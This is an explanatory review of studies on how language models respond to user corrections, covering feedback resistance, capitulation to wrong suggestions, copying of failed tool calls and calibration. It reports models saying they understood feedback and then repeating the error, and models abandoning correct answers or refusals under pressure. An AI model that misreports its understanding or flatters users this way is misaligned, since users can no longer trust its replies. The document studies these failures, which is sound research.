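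The multiple-choice results are the clearest evidence of persistence. A GPQA question has four options, so a solver that never repeated an answer would reach the right one by its fourth try, even if it learned nothing from the explanations. If a question was still unsolved after ten rounds, the solver must have gone back to options it had been told were wrong (or given an answer that the grading program couldn't read). Jiang and colleagues observed that models often stayed with one or two options from round to round.

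Both versions of Claude became nearly perfect at ordinary multiplication. No model scored above 20% on hexadecimal multiplication, even though the feedback showed the intermediate products and hid only the final addition. GPT-4.1 mini was itself imperfect at base 16, which lowered the target, but the solvers still missed it.

### Bad feedback or a model that doesn't use it

To find out why errors remained, the team had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, read the exchanges in which the two Claude solvers never reached the right answer. It attributed most of these failures to resistance, meaning that the solver received clear, accurate feedback but failed to use it.

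| Task | Solver | Resistance | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | With extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | With extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | With extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
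| MMLU Pro | With extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

Poor feedback accounts for at least a quarter of the failures on TriviaQA and MMLU Pro, where the feedback model had only the final answer. It is much rarer on AIME and GPQA, where the feedback model also had a full solution, so "near-perfect" fits the feedback on those two benchmarks better. The GPQA percentages appear to come from very few failures, since 85.7% and 14.3% match six and one out of seven.

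Two people checked a sample of 50 errors per task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, so its labels are probably not arbitrary. The definition of resistance is more questionable. The instructions to o4-mini, printed in the appendix, offered six labels, including one for problems beyond the model's knowledge. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they reduced the six to three. A solver that can't do base-16 arithmetic will fail to use even excellent feedback about it, and calling that "resistance" is misleading. The same appendix indicates that o4-mini saw only the first five rounds of each exchange.

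One example of resistance in the paper is open to doubt. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It answered wheat and mentioned the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. The feedback was that it should look for the cereal that researchers first targeted for higher yields, and Scout answered wheat again. Historians usually trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's work on wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, so Scout may have been right. But wheat was wrong according to the answer key, which the feedback model had to defend. The experiment may therefore have counted a correct answer as a failure to learn.

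In another example, about a homeowner who had missed two insurance payments before her house burned down, o4-mini itself judged the feedback wrong. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback repeatedly stated that the insurer had to pay only if she had paid on time, which led the solver away from the answer in the answer key. The worked multiplication example in the appendix also contains an error, as its four partial products add up to 242,720,910 but the printed total is 242,579,910. This error is probably confined to the example, since both Claude models did almost perfectly on that task.

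### Making the model try something else

Jiang and colleagues tried to get solvers that kept repeating themselves to vary their answers by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. All the solvers except Claude with extended thinking had run at zero, where the model always picks the most likely word. For Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, the researchers raised the temperature by 0.15 each round. The answers became more varied, but few of the new ones were right, and accuracy barely improved.

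They then combined the rising temperature with a filter. In each round the model produced 25 answers, a program threw out any that had already failed, and one of the rest became the next attempt. If none were left, the program picked one of the 25 at random. The filter uses only the feedback that earlier answers were wrong. It clearly improved the scores, but they stayed below the target on every task.

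Some GPQA questions remained unsolved with filtering. Each question has only three wrong options, so the filter could let through a new wrong answer at most three times. For a question to stay unsolved for ten rounds, all 25 answers in most of those rounds must have repeated rejected options. Pressing "regenerate" a few times would not have corrected such an error.

### The disputed role of confidence

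Jiang and colleagues changed their account of the cause between versions of the paper. The earlier abstract lists overconfidence among the explanations that the experiments ruled out. The abstract published at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, says that a model's confidence on a question predicts whether it will resist correction. The finding reversed because the revised paper uses a new measure of confidence.

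The old measure was the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to each token, or chunk of text, as it wrote the answer. The formula is exp[(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ], where *T* is the number of tokens and *p*ₜ the probability of each one. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6. The score was a good guide to whether the first answer was right, but not to whether feedback would correct it. On GPQA the gains from feedback were largest at medium confidence, and on TriviaQA they followed no pattern.

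A token-based score mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. When asked what breaker a circuit needs, a model may put nearly all its probability on 15 amps but split it between "15 amps", "a 15-amp breaker" and "use 15 A". Each wording then gets a fairly low probability, so the score wrongly suggests uncertainty about the fact.

Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations, or made-up answers. For their version, Jiang and colleagues drew 50 answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7, grouped them by final answer and estimated the probability *P*ᵢ of each group from the probabilities of the answers in it. The entropy is *H* = −Σ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ. If all 50 answers agree, it is 0. With natural logarithms, an 80–20 split between two answers gives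 0.50, an even split gives 0.69, and ten equally likely answers give 2.30. A low value means the model keeps giving the same answer, even if the wording varies.

Measured this way, higher confidence did go with greater resistance. The repair rate was close to zero where entropy was lowest and between 0.4 and 0.8 where entropy was high. The earlier claim to have ruled out confidence as an explanation was therefore too strong, and anyone who cites the paper for it is relying on a result that the team has since replaced. The old test still appears in an appendix to the revised version.

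The new result may be partly circular, though. According to the paper, the prompt for the 50 answers already includes the solver's previous answer and the feedback on it. If all 50 then repeat the rejected answer, the correction has already failed, and the low entropy mostly reflects that failure rather than predicting it. Measuring the spread of answers before any feedback would be a fairer test of whether confidence makes a model resist correction. The model also gets most low-entropy questions right, so the repair rate there may be based on only a few errors. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot definitively explain the mechanism.

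Other possible explanations had less support. The team used Wikipedia page views as a rough sign of how often a subject appears in training data, and found no consistent link between familiarity and Llama 3.3's response to feedback. Models weren't reliably more resistant to feedback on harder problems either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit.

The three Llama models also tended to fail on different questions. At least one of them left 29 GPQA questions unsolved, but all three failed on only 2 of those. All three failed on 30 of 163 such questions on MMLU Pro, and on 5 of 14 on AIME, where the overlap was greatest. If the questions themselves were the problem, every model should have failed on the same ones. A user who is stuck with an answer that looks wrong therefore has a reason to ask a different model, although agreement between two models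 proves little.

### Models that claim to have understood

Jiang and colleagues also asked the solvers whether they understood the feedback and whether it changed their view of the problem. Across all models and tasks, the solvers answered yes to the first question more than 95% of the time and to the second more than 96% of the time.

In one case Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is one half, because the line of points equally far from the centre and the nearest corner divides each quarter of the rectangle into two equal parts. Scout answered one quarter because it assumed that the region was a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The feedback explained that the boundary is a slanting line. Scout replied that its understanding had changed and described the slanting boundary correctly.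 In its next attempt it mentioned the same lines, then described a square and again gave one quarter. ChatGPT similarly spelled out all four e's in "seventeen" and still counted three.

The finding holds up, but it does not mean that models ignore 95% of the feedback they claim to accept. The solvers said they accepted the feedback almost every time, and many of their wrong answers did become right. But they said so just as readily when they went on to repeat the same mistake, so a user couldn't tell from the reply whether the mistake had been fixed. Likewise, when a chatbot says "you're right, I've updated my answer", the user can't know whether the new answer is right without checking it.

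### Later models and everyday feedback

The newest solvers in the experiment date from spring 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone has repeated it with 2026 models. Stronger models will make fewer mistakes on these exams, but that doesn't show how they respond to correction of the mistakes they still make. The exams also differ from technical advice, where models might respond to correction better or worse. Each exam question has one answer that a program can check, whereas advice about an unknown plant may need a warning or a refusal to guess. On the other hand, a user who knows that bleach and vinegar release chlorine can state the danger in one sentence, without masking any of it.

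A more recent paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), compares how often a model fixes a flawed response with and without feedback on the flaw. On 1,000 naturalistic examples, a large model resolved 89% of the issues with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without it. Both models did better on 2,000 artificial examples, where the large model resolved 95.6% with feedback and 86.3% without it, and the small model resolved 77.9% and 42.7%.

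The setup is too different for this to count as a replication, but it includes a comparison that Jiang and colleagues lack, because their solvers were always told at least that the answer was wrong. Much of what looks like a response to correction may come from simply trying again, especially in a large model. The small model gained more from feedback but still left 47% of the naturalistic issues unresolved, compared with 11% for the large one. This gap matters for products like ChatGPT's voice mode, where the weaker model may handle the user's objection itself.

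## Experiments on what makes a correction work

A user who types "that's wrong, it's 15 amps" both objects to the chatbot's answer and supplies another one. Jiang and colleagues masked the final answer in their feedback, so their results don't show how much supplying an answer helps. Experiments that vary the objection and the supplied answer separately suggest that most of the benefit comes from the supplied answer, and that many models accept a wrong answer almost as readily as a correct one. Other experiments edit the earlier mistake or remove it from the context, to test how much leaving it there makes the model repeat it.

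### Objecting without an answer, and answering without an objection

Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, and it answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly. He then continued each conversation from the same first answer with different second messages, so any difference in the next answer came from the second message.

| The user's second message | Repaired, of 81 | Lost, of 119 | Accuracy afterwards |
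|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects, with no alternative | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

Stating the right answer gave a repair rate of 70% without an objection and 80% with one. "I think that's wrong", with no alternative, repaired only 15% of the errors and cost the model 60% of its right answers. A user who said this after every answer would have halved the model's accuracy. A plausible wrong answer, stated without any objection, displaced 65% of the right ones. (Most of the right answers that the model seemed to lose after an objection with the correct answer are artefacts of the scoring program.)

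Tran concludes that the supplied answer changes the model's answer and the objection does not. This is slightly too strong, because the bare objection unsettled 71 right answers, and pairing the wrong alternative with an objection cut its success from 77 to 30. Tran doesn't explain that drop. An open challenge may make a model more likely to keep its answer, or the five phrases he used for the challenge may differ from the plain statement in some other way.

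Asking again repaired no errors partly because the message told the model not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong. With a neutral "Again, briefly", the model repaired 4 errors, which is still very few. Otherwise, everyday phrasing made little difference to the results. Giving the right answer after "I think it's" corrected a wrong answer on 29.5% of all 200 questions, compared with 4.5% for "I think you might be off". The highest possible figure was 40.5%, because the model had already answered the other questions correctly.

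The pattern held in twelve combinations of seven models and three sets of questions. An objection that included the right answer corrected between 48 and 116 answers out of 200, compared with 0 to 11 for asking again. Microsoft's Phi-4 handled the messages best, showing that a model can accept good corrections while rejecting most bad ones. It adopted the right answer 50 times without losing any right answers of its own, and it gave up only 8 of about 140 right answers when the user objected with a wrong alternative.

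Supplying the answer worked less well in arithmetic. When the model had to answer 200 school maths problems briefly, it got 188 wrong and corrected 14 of those when asked again. Telling it the right answer then fixed 44% of the remaining 174 errors, compared with 10% for "Try again". Husk's corrections in the "seventeen" video also failed, although that case differs because it involved a voice model counting letters.

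### Errors that outlast a second request

Asking Qwen once for another answer had fixed none of its 81 errors, so Tran tried other methods. Asking repeatedly had fixed two errors by the fifth question and three by the tenth. Starting a new chat fixed none. Stating the right answer in the third message fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing.

In the new chat, the model was almost bound to give the same wrong answer again, because the chat contained only the original question and Tran had set the model to always pick the most probable next word. A new chat may still help in a product such as ChatGPT, whose answers vary by chance.

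He also let the model reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident. It abstained on 94% of the persistent errors, which would be a good outcome for dangerous advice, but also on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly.

To check the pattern, Tran ran two replications, fixing the questions, messages and pass mark in advance. His claim would fail for a model if any message that didn't give an answer repaired 15% or more of that model's persistent errors. The table gives the repair rates. "Prompted" means a message that asked for an answer without naming one, and the last two columns show the results when the third message contained a sentence from a reference document.

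| Model | Persistent errors | Asked again | New chat | Prompted | Right answer stated | Sentence with the answer | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first set | 81 | 1% | 0% | 6% | 78% | 67% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 3% | 92% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 9% | 89% | 68% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 72% | 76% | 2% |
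| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 92% | 69% | 11% |

No message without an answer reached 15% under the planned scoring. When a language model judged the replies instead, with a closer reading of the disputed ones, the prompt reached exactly 15% for Llama, so the claim that none reached 15% narrowly failed for that model. Scoring made a bigger difference for Mistral, whose 72% drops to 55% on a closer reading, because the program gave credit to any reply that contained the right answer, even replies that mentioned it only to reject it.

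The sentences are the most useful part for anyone who can't state the answer. A search program ranked sentences from documents about each question by how well their words matched the question, and Tran gave the model the top one. Together, the four models corrected 90 of 111 errors when the sentence contained the answer and 20 of 330 when it did not. A sentence without the answer also made the models abandon between 22% and 70% of their right answers, depending on the model. Pasting in something vaguely relevant is therefore risky, and only a person who already knows the answer can check beforehand whether the sentence contains it.

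Tran's single-author preprint covers short factual questions and open models much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Tran began with two hypotheses about confidence, neither of which was supported, and noticed the effect of supplied answers in the data afterwards, so the replications are stronger evidence for that effect than the initial finding. He also didn't ask the models to reason step by step about a disputed answer, which might correct errors that simply repeating the question does not.

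### "Are you sure?" and "Shouldn't it be 36?"

Commercial models also differ in how they respond to an objection. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested five models in conversations of four turns. The user asks a maths word problem, the model answers, the user questions the answer, and the model replies again. The user's second message took one of three forms:

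- "Are you sure?"
- "Are you sure that … is correct?", with the model's own answer filled in
- "Shouldn't it be 36?"

The researchers chose 36 because it is a realistic size for an answer but not the answer to any of the problems. Nobody in this experiment supplies a right answer.

There were 2,511 problems with a solution and 2,600 without one. In one of the unsolvable problems, Faye lays out 16 rows with −6 crayons in each, and the question is how many crayons she has. Claude multiplied the numbers and gave −96. To pass an unsolvable problem, a model had to decline to give a number. The ranges in the last two columns are for the solvable problems and cover the three forms of objection.

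| Model | Solvable problems right at first | Unsolvable problems declined at first | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a smaller distilled version | 95% | 18% | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 40% | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

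DeepSeek's high repair rate came at a heavy price. It had only about 125 wrong answers to repair, and it abandoned between roughly 740 and 1,040 right ones. GPT-4o hardly ever gave up a right answer, but it repeated more than 70% of its wrong ones. Claude came out between them on errors, though its percentages correspond to just 51 wrong answers, and GPT-4o's to 67. (An appendix puts DeepSeek's accuracy after the objection at 37%, which doesn't fit the main results. Those imply at least 56%.)

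It was reasonable for GPT-4o to keep its answers, even if that looks stubborn, because two of the three objections contained no information about the problem and the third was false. The experiment didn't test what GPT-4o would do if the user supplied the right number, which is the case where Tran's models improved most.

When the user suggested 36 as the answer to unsolvable problems, Claude gave that number 1,127 times. Only about 580 of these can be new wrong answers to problems it had already got wrong, so more than 500 must come from problems it had correctly declined to answer. That is about half of all the problems it had declined. Phi-4, which resisted wrong suggestions well in Tran's trivia test, gave up 22.6% of its correct refusals after "Shouldn't it be 36?", compared with 2.5 to 3.6% after the other two objections. GPT-4o showed no tendency to adopt the number.

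Technical questions, such as which plant a photo shows, are often unanswerable in this sense. If the chatbot rightly declines to answer and the user then asks "isn't it just wild carrot?", it could switch to a dangerous identification. The experiment used only maths, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since, so the exact rates won't carry over, but Lachenmaier and colleagues expect the general pattern to hold.

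### Editing the answer instead of objecting to it

An objection leaves the mistake in the context, so *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) proposes a chat interface in which users can correct or delete earlier turns. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such edits. The user corrects the wrong passage in the model's reply and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues from there. In the breaker example, the user would change the text to "14-gauge copper cable needs a breaker of at most 15 amps, so" and let the model finish the sentence.

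The main experiments had no human users. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, read each wrong answer and the solution, pointed out the first serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. In one condition, the software sent this feedback as an ordinary message. In another, GPT-5 mini also edited the earlier reply to include the fix. In the third, the edited reply went in a new message, and the whole conversation was kept, including the original mistake. The table shows accuracy after nine rounds of feedback on 500 hard maths problems and 126 GPQA science questions without answer options.

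| Task | Model | First answer | Ordinary message | Edited reply sent as a message | Edited in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% | 92.8% |
| Maths | Gemma-3-4B | 49.2% | 82.8% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 46.0% | 61.1% | 69.1% |
| GPQA | Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% | 27.0% | 51.6% | 53.2% |

Editing in place always worked best, but not always because it removed the old text. On GPQA, Gemma gained nearly as much when the mistake stayed in the conversation and the edited reply followed it, so most of the benefit there came from turning the criticism into a finished piece of reasoning. For Qwen on the maths problems, the edited message didn't help, and the whole gain came from continuing directly from the corrected text. The editor was a much stronger model than the ones it corrected, so its greater ability may also have contributed to the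 gains. However, a check found only 40.6% of its maths edits for Gemma appropriate, and a competent human editor might do better.

Logic puzzles allowed a more detailed analysis because a program can check every cell of the answer, a grid showing, for example, which person lives in which house. Here the user's message did supply answers, since the feedback named up to four wrong cells and gave their correct values. Choi and colleagues used three ratios to compare each grid with the next one. Suppose a grid has 12 right cells and 8 wrong ones, and the feedback corrects 4 of the wrong ones.

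| Measure | What it counts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-preserving ratio | Right cells that stay right | 11 of 12, or 92% |
| Feedback acceptance ratio | Cells named in the feedback that become right | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Correction through reasoning ratio | Wrong cells not named in the feedback that become right | 1 of 4, or 25% |

With ordinary messages, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout. But as the conversation grew, they adopted fewer of the corrected values they were given, and the share of errors they fixed without having them pointed out eventually fell below 10%. With editing in place, they adopted more of the corrections in the later rounds and fixed more of the errors that hadn't been pointed out in every round.

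Part of the decline could reflect harder puzzles, since the cells still wrong after eight rounds are the ones that earlier feedback failed to fix. The researchers therefore regenerated the same replies with only the problem, the latest answer and the latest feedback in the context. The older history helped the models preserve correct cells, but it made Gemma and Llama worse at correcting cells that the feedback hadn't named. Its effect on accepting the named corrections varied by model. So the older history has an effect of its own, but it preserves correct cells as well as wrong ones.

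In a further test, deleting the wrong passage helped a little, and having something correct to put in its place helped far more. When the feedback pointed to the error without suggesting a fix, Qwen solved 20 of the 126 GPQA questions with ordinary messages and 29 with editing in place. With suggested fixes, it solved 58 and 87.

Fifteen people who had each written a paper in English also tried both methods on summaries of papers they knew. They rated editing in place higher on all five questions, especially for causing less fatigue, and rated a free mixture of the two methods highest. One complaint was that editing is hard when you don't know how to fix the text yourself. Editing in place also requires the provider to let users have a model continue from an edited reply. Choi and colleagues note that most commercial providers don't allow this, so they tested only open models.

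### Why a failed attempt tends to come back

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, looked for the cause in small agents. An agent is a program in which a model acts by writing commands, called tool calls, such as one that looks up a contact or saves a file. When a call fails, the software normally adds the call and its error message to the context and asks the model to continue. The error message should make the same call less likely. Gumaan measured whether it did, using the change in log-probability:

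log *P*(failed call | context after the failure) − log *P*(failed call | context before it)

If the error message worked, this value would be negative. It was positive for all six models he tested, averaging 17.38, or 1.03 per token. Since *e* to the power 1.03 is 2.8, the record of the failure made each token of the failed call nearly three times as likely on average. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the model always chose the most probable token, it reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of test items after the failure and on none before it.

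The 19% is an average over models that differed widely. Three SmolLM2 models repeated the failing call on 43%, 41% and 27% of items, Qwen2.5-0.5B did so on 3%, and the other two never did. The 0% beforehand is also less striking than it sounds, because Gumaan made the failing calls himself by damaging correct ones, for example by leaving out a required detail. A model was therefore unlikely to produce that exact string before it appeared in the context.

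To test whether the models had misread the error, he replaced the error message with a neutral "Call recorded." The models were still almost as likely to repeat the failed call. He estimates that the mere presence of the call in the context accounts for 83% of the increase in its likelihood. Making the error message shorter or more helpful had no measurable effect. Quoting the failed call in the message made a repeat slightly more likely, and recording the same failure twice made it more likely still.

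Gumaan attributes this to copying. Language models learn from text in which names, phrases and lines of code recur, so a string that has appeared once is a good guess for what comes next. Researchers have found parts of these models, known as induction heads, that match the current text to a similar earlier stretch and raise the probability of whatever followed it. When an agent has to write another call, the failed call is the nearest example to copy. The correct call also becomes more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one, but its probability rises much less.

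He then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work through 24 tasks on its own under different treatments of its failures.

| What the software does after a failure | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Also tells the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| Replaces the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
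| Keeps the call but blocks the model from writing it again | 8% | 42% |
| Deletes the failed attempt entirely | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt led to the most repetition. It restored the context that had produced the mistake, so a model that always takes the most probable token makes the mistake again. Tran's new chats have the same limitation, which Gumaan says is specific to models run without randomness. The instruction not to repeat did not clearly reduce repetition, although the agent solved more tasks with it. Blocking the call stopped most of the repetition but did not help the agent solve more tasks, since it still had to find the right answer.

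There is only weak evidence for advising chat users never to repeat the wrong answer in a correction, even though "not 30 amps" puts "30 amps" into the context again. In the maths conversations, Mistral repaired the most errors when the user's question quoted its answer. Gumaan's models are also very small, with no more than 1.7 billion weights, and within each family the effect was weaker in the larger model.

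Larger models are also affected. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put a wrong answer in the context of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply, and then asked the question without correcting the answer. Performance fell by 38% on problems about shapes and 40% on programming problems. The tests were small, with 43 and 50 problems, and the programming set included only problems that each model had already failed once. In smaller models, performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes in the conversation rose from one to five.

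Reasoning before answering may offer some protection. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total over many turns. The researchers planted errors in the earlier totals, and the more errors they planted, the more new ones the models made. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before each answer did not. A model can therefore overcome the tendency to copy, at least when the context contains everything it needs. Reasoning may help less when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, which could be why Claude 3.7 with extended thinking still left errors uncorrected after ten rounds of good feedback.

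### When the user doesn't know the right answer

Copying would also explain why supplied answers work so well. The model can copy "15 amps" from the user's message as easily as "30 amps" from its own reply, and the user's message is more recent. Qwen and Llama usually repeated the supplied answer word for word. But copying can't fully explain the results, because Phi-4 adopted right answers far more often than wrong ones. Whatever the mechanism, most of the models could not reliably distinguish a knowledgeable user from a mistaken one.

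In Tran's figures for Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy after the user's suggestions depends heavily on how often the user is right. If a share *u* of the suggestions are right, and the user is equally reliable on every question, accuracy afterwards is 0.83*u* + 0.215(1 − *u*). The model scored 59.5% before any suggestions, so they improve its accuracy only if more than about 62% of them are right, slightly above the model's own score. If half are right, accuracy falls to 52%. The risk was much smaller with Phi-4, which started at 70% and would have ended at 95% if every suggestion had been right and at 71% if every one had been wrong.

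Someone asking which breaker to fit, or whether a plant is safe to touch, usually can't tell which side of that line they are on. Asking "are you sure?" doesn't solve the problem, because models varied so much in how readily they changed their answers that a change proves little. If the user guesses an alternative, the model may repeat it back with a confident explanation. Tran's sentences suggest that it works better to give the model text from a source that addresses the exact question, such as the table of breaker sizes in the electrical code. This corrected about two thirds or more of the persistent errors when the text contained the answer. However, the user has to find a reliable source first, and should check the chatbot's reply against it.

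## Confidence, and why models keep some answers and abandon others

A chatbot that recommends a 30-amp breaker for 14-gauge cable usually sounds as sure as one that recommends 15 amps, so the user can't tell from its tone which answer to dispute. Tone still affects whether the user objects. A model's confidence can also be measured as the probability it assigns to an answer, which affects whether it keeps that answer after an objection.

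### Why a wrong answer sounds certain

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training produces confident errors and ordinary testing preserves them. Most of the team worked at OpenAI.

Kalai and colleagues begin with the text from which a model first learns. Some facts in it, such as the spelling of common words, follow a pattern. People's birthdays don't, so a model that has met a birthday once or never has no way to work it out. The researchers derive a minimum error rate by comparing two tasks, writing statements and sorting true statements from false ones. Any language model can be used to sort statements, by accepting those to which it assigns more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, so where it can't tell true from false, it must also write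 falsehoods. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

After its initial training, a model's probabilities are still informative. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated at that stage. Of the answers it assigned a 70% probability, about 70% were right. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for answers that score well.

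They attribute much of what happens in that later training to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so a model trained for high scores should always guess. The guess also has to be specific to earn the point, which favours an exact date over "some time in autumn". If tests deducted a point for each error, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and "I don't know" would score better. Nine of ten popular tests in their review mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

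Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in a test's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% carry penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% target, which doesn't follow from its formula.) With a 90% target for questions about wiring, a chatbot would need nine right answers to make up for one wrong answer about a breaker.

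The argument explains why a model has an incentive to bluff, but not how much bluffing comes from test scores. It also explains little about how models respond to correction, because an exam question gets only one answer. Suppose a model assigns 40% to answer A and 30% each to B and C. It answers A, and a user then says A is wrong. If users object to wrong answers twice as often as to right ones, the probability of A falls to 0.4/(0.4 + 2 × 0.6), or 25%, while B and C rise to 37.5% each. A model that guesses to maximize its score should now switch to B or C. Yet the solvers in Jiang and colleagues' experiment kept returning to options that the feedback had ruled out.

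Capitulation is just as hard to explain this way. After the same objection, a model that was 95% sure should still be about 90% sure and keep its answer. In Tran's trivia test, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 60% of its right answers after a bare "I think that's wrong", and it seems unlikely that its confidence in all of them was low enough to justify the change.

### One model that clings and gives in

The same model can keep some answers and abandon others for different reasons. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), by Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues from Google DeepMind and University College London, separated two of these reasons by controlling whether a model could see its own first answer.

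In the first stage, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, for example whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. In the second stage, it received advice presented as coming from another language model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers made up both the advice, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no answer, and the accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. They also either left the model's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". They could not have hidden the first answer from human volunteers, because people remember what they have just said.

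These choices produced 36 versions of each question. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered every version of 2,000 questions. The last column compares its final confidence in its first choice with the confidence an ideal reasoner would have. The 12% is calculated from the other published rates.

| Adviser's answer | Model's first answer | Model changed its answer | Final confidence compared with the ideal |
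|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | about 12% | 0.00 |
| None | Shown | 0% | +0.21 |
| Same | Hidden | almost 0% | +0.05 |
| Same | Shown | 0% | +0.09 |
| Opposite | Hidden | 85.0% | −0.30 |
| Opposite | Shown | 39.2% | +0.09 |

Seeing its own answer made the model more confident, although the answer contained no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from research on how people come to think better of an option because they chose it. The model also gave too much weight to opposing advice. With the first answer hidden, its confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have when the adviser disagreed, and rose 1.1 times as far as it should have when the adviser agreed.

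Bayes' rule gives the ideal change in confidence. If the model's initial confidence is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, its confidence should become *p*(1 − *a*)/[*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]. A model that starts at 75% and hears disagreement from an adviser with 70% accuracy should fall to 56% and narrowly keep its answer. If its confidence falls 2.58 times as far, it ends at 27% and switches. When the model can see its first answer, the researchers estimate that its confidence falls 2.0 times as far as it should, but seeing the answer also adds about 21 points, so it ends just under 60%. These figures apply averages to an invented case, but they show how the same model can be far too easily swayed in one version of a question and end close to the ideal confidence in the other.

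A user's chat almost always resembles the version in which the model could see its own answer. In that version, the two errors nearly cancelled on average, so the model was only slightly overconfident after disagreement. But when the adviser gave no answer, nothing offset the boost from the visible answer, and the model never changed its answer. That could help explain why asking again corrects so few errors, while supplying an answer corrects so many.

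The model's initial confidence also mattered, and its effect was abrupt. When the answer was hidden and the adviser was right half the time, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%. On a question with two options, that adviser is no better than a coin toss and should have had no influence. The threshold rose to 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence before the advice, so their result avoids the possible circularity in Jiang and colleagues' finding on semantic entropy.

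Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong in one in twenty of the answers it holds with 95% confidence. Such errors are rare, but a user's objection is least likely to change them.

### Copying or loyalty to its own answer

Gumaan's small agents repeated failed commands mostly because they copied text already in front of them. Kumaran and colleagues tested that explanation for Gemma by asking which of two numbers was even and presenting the wrong answer as the model's own. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own right answers, so it wasn't simply copying. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, although in some versions of the test the adviser also endorsed the error.

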